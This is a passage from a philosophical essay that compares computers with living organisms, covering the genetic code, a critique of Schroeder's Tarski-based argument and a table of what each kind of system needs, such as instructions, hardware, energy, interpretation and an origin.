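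Living cells are a better test because no engineer set them up. A gene is a sequence of chemical units, and the cell's machinery uses each group of three to select a building block for a protein. Another chemistry could have matched the groups with different building blocks, so the code is somewhat like the choice between binary and decimal. Yet the cell makes its proteins without understanding its genes and without anyone reading the sequence.

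Schroeder also argues that a machine able to supply meanings for a Turing machine must be more powerful than a Turing machine. He bases this on Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently rich formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. But settling what one output stands for is a much smaller task than defining truth for a whole language, and he would need a further argument to show that the smaller task requires extra computing power.

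The table compares these requirements with what an organism receives.

| Requirement | Where a computer gets it | Where an organism gets it | Could a system supply its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with definite effects | The designers of its processor and languages | A genetic code and the machinery that reads it, both from its parents | It could redesign them, but not the physical laws they depend on |
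| Hardware | Factories | A parent's cell, which grows by taking in materials | Yes, in principle, if it could make and install its own parts |
| Energy | Usually the mains | Food or sunlight | It could collect energy but not create it |
| Someone to interpret its results | Usually its users | Nobody, as long as the results have the right effects in its body | Yes, if it acts on the results itself |
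| A beginning | Its designers | Its parents and, much further back, chemistry without any designer | No |

An organism doesn't supply any of these from nothing either, though unlike a computer it has organisational closure.

Most of the difference between computers and organisms in this respect is an engineering problem. Software can already replace its own source code. A future system could also design its own instruction set, run a chip factory and collect sunlight, though none of that is close. Von Neumann worked out how a pattern in a cellular automaton could construct a copy of itself, but a physical system would also have to mine metals and repair the machines that make its chips. It might need a whole industry of its own to stop depending on human industry.

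Better engineering wouldn't help with the other requirements. No system can keep working without a source of energy, act without any laws that determine the effects of its actions, or write the first instructions it ever follows. A system that people build also can't have a history without people in it, because even if every program it runs began as random bytes, somebody built the computer and chose the language. Living things have a history without any designer, but they started from chemistry they didn't choose.
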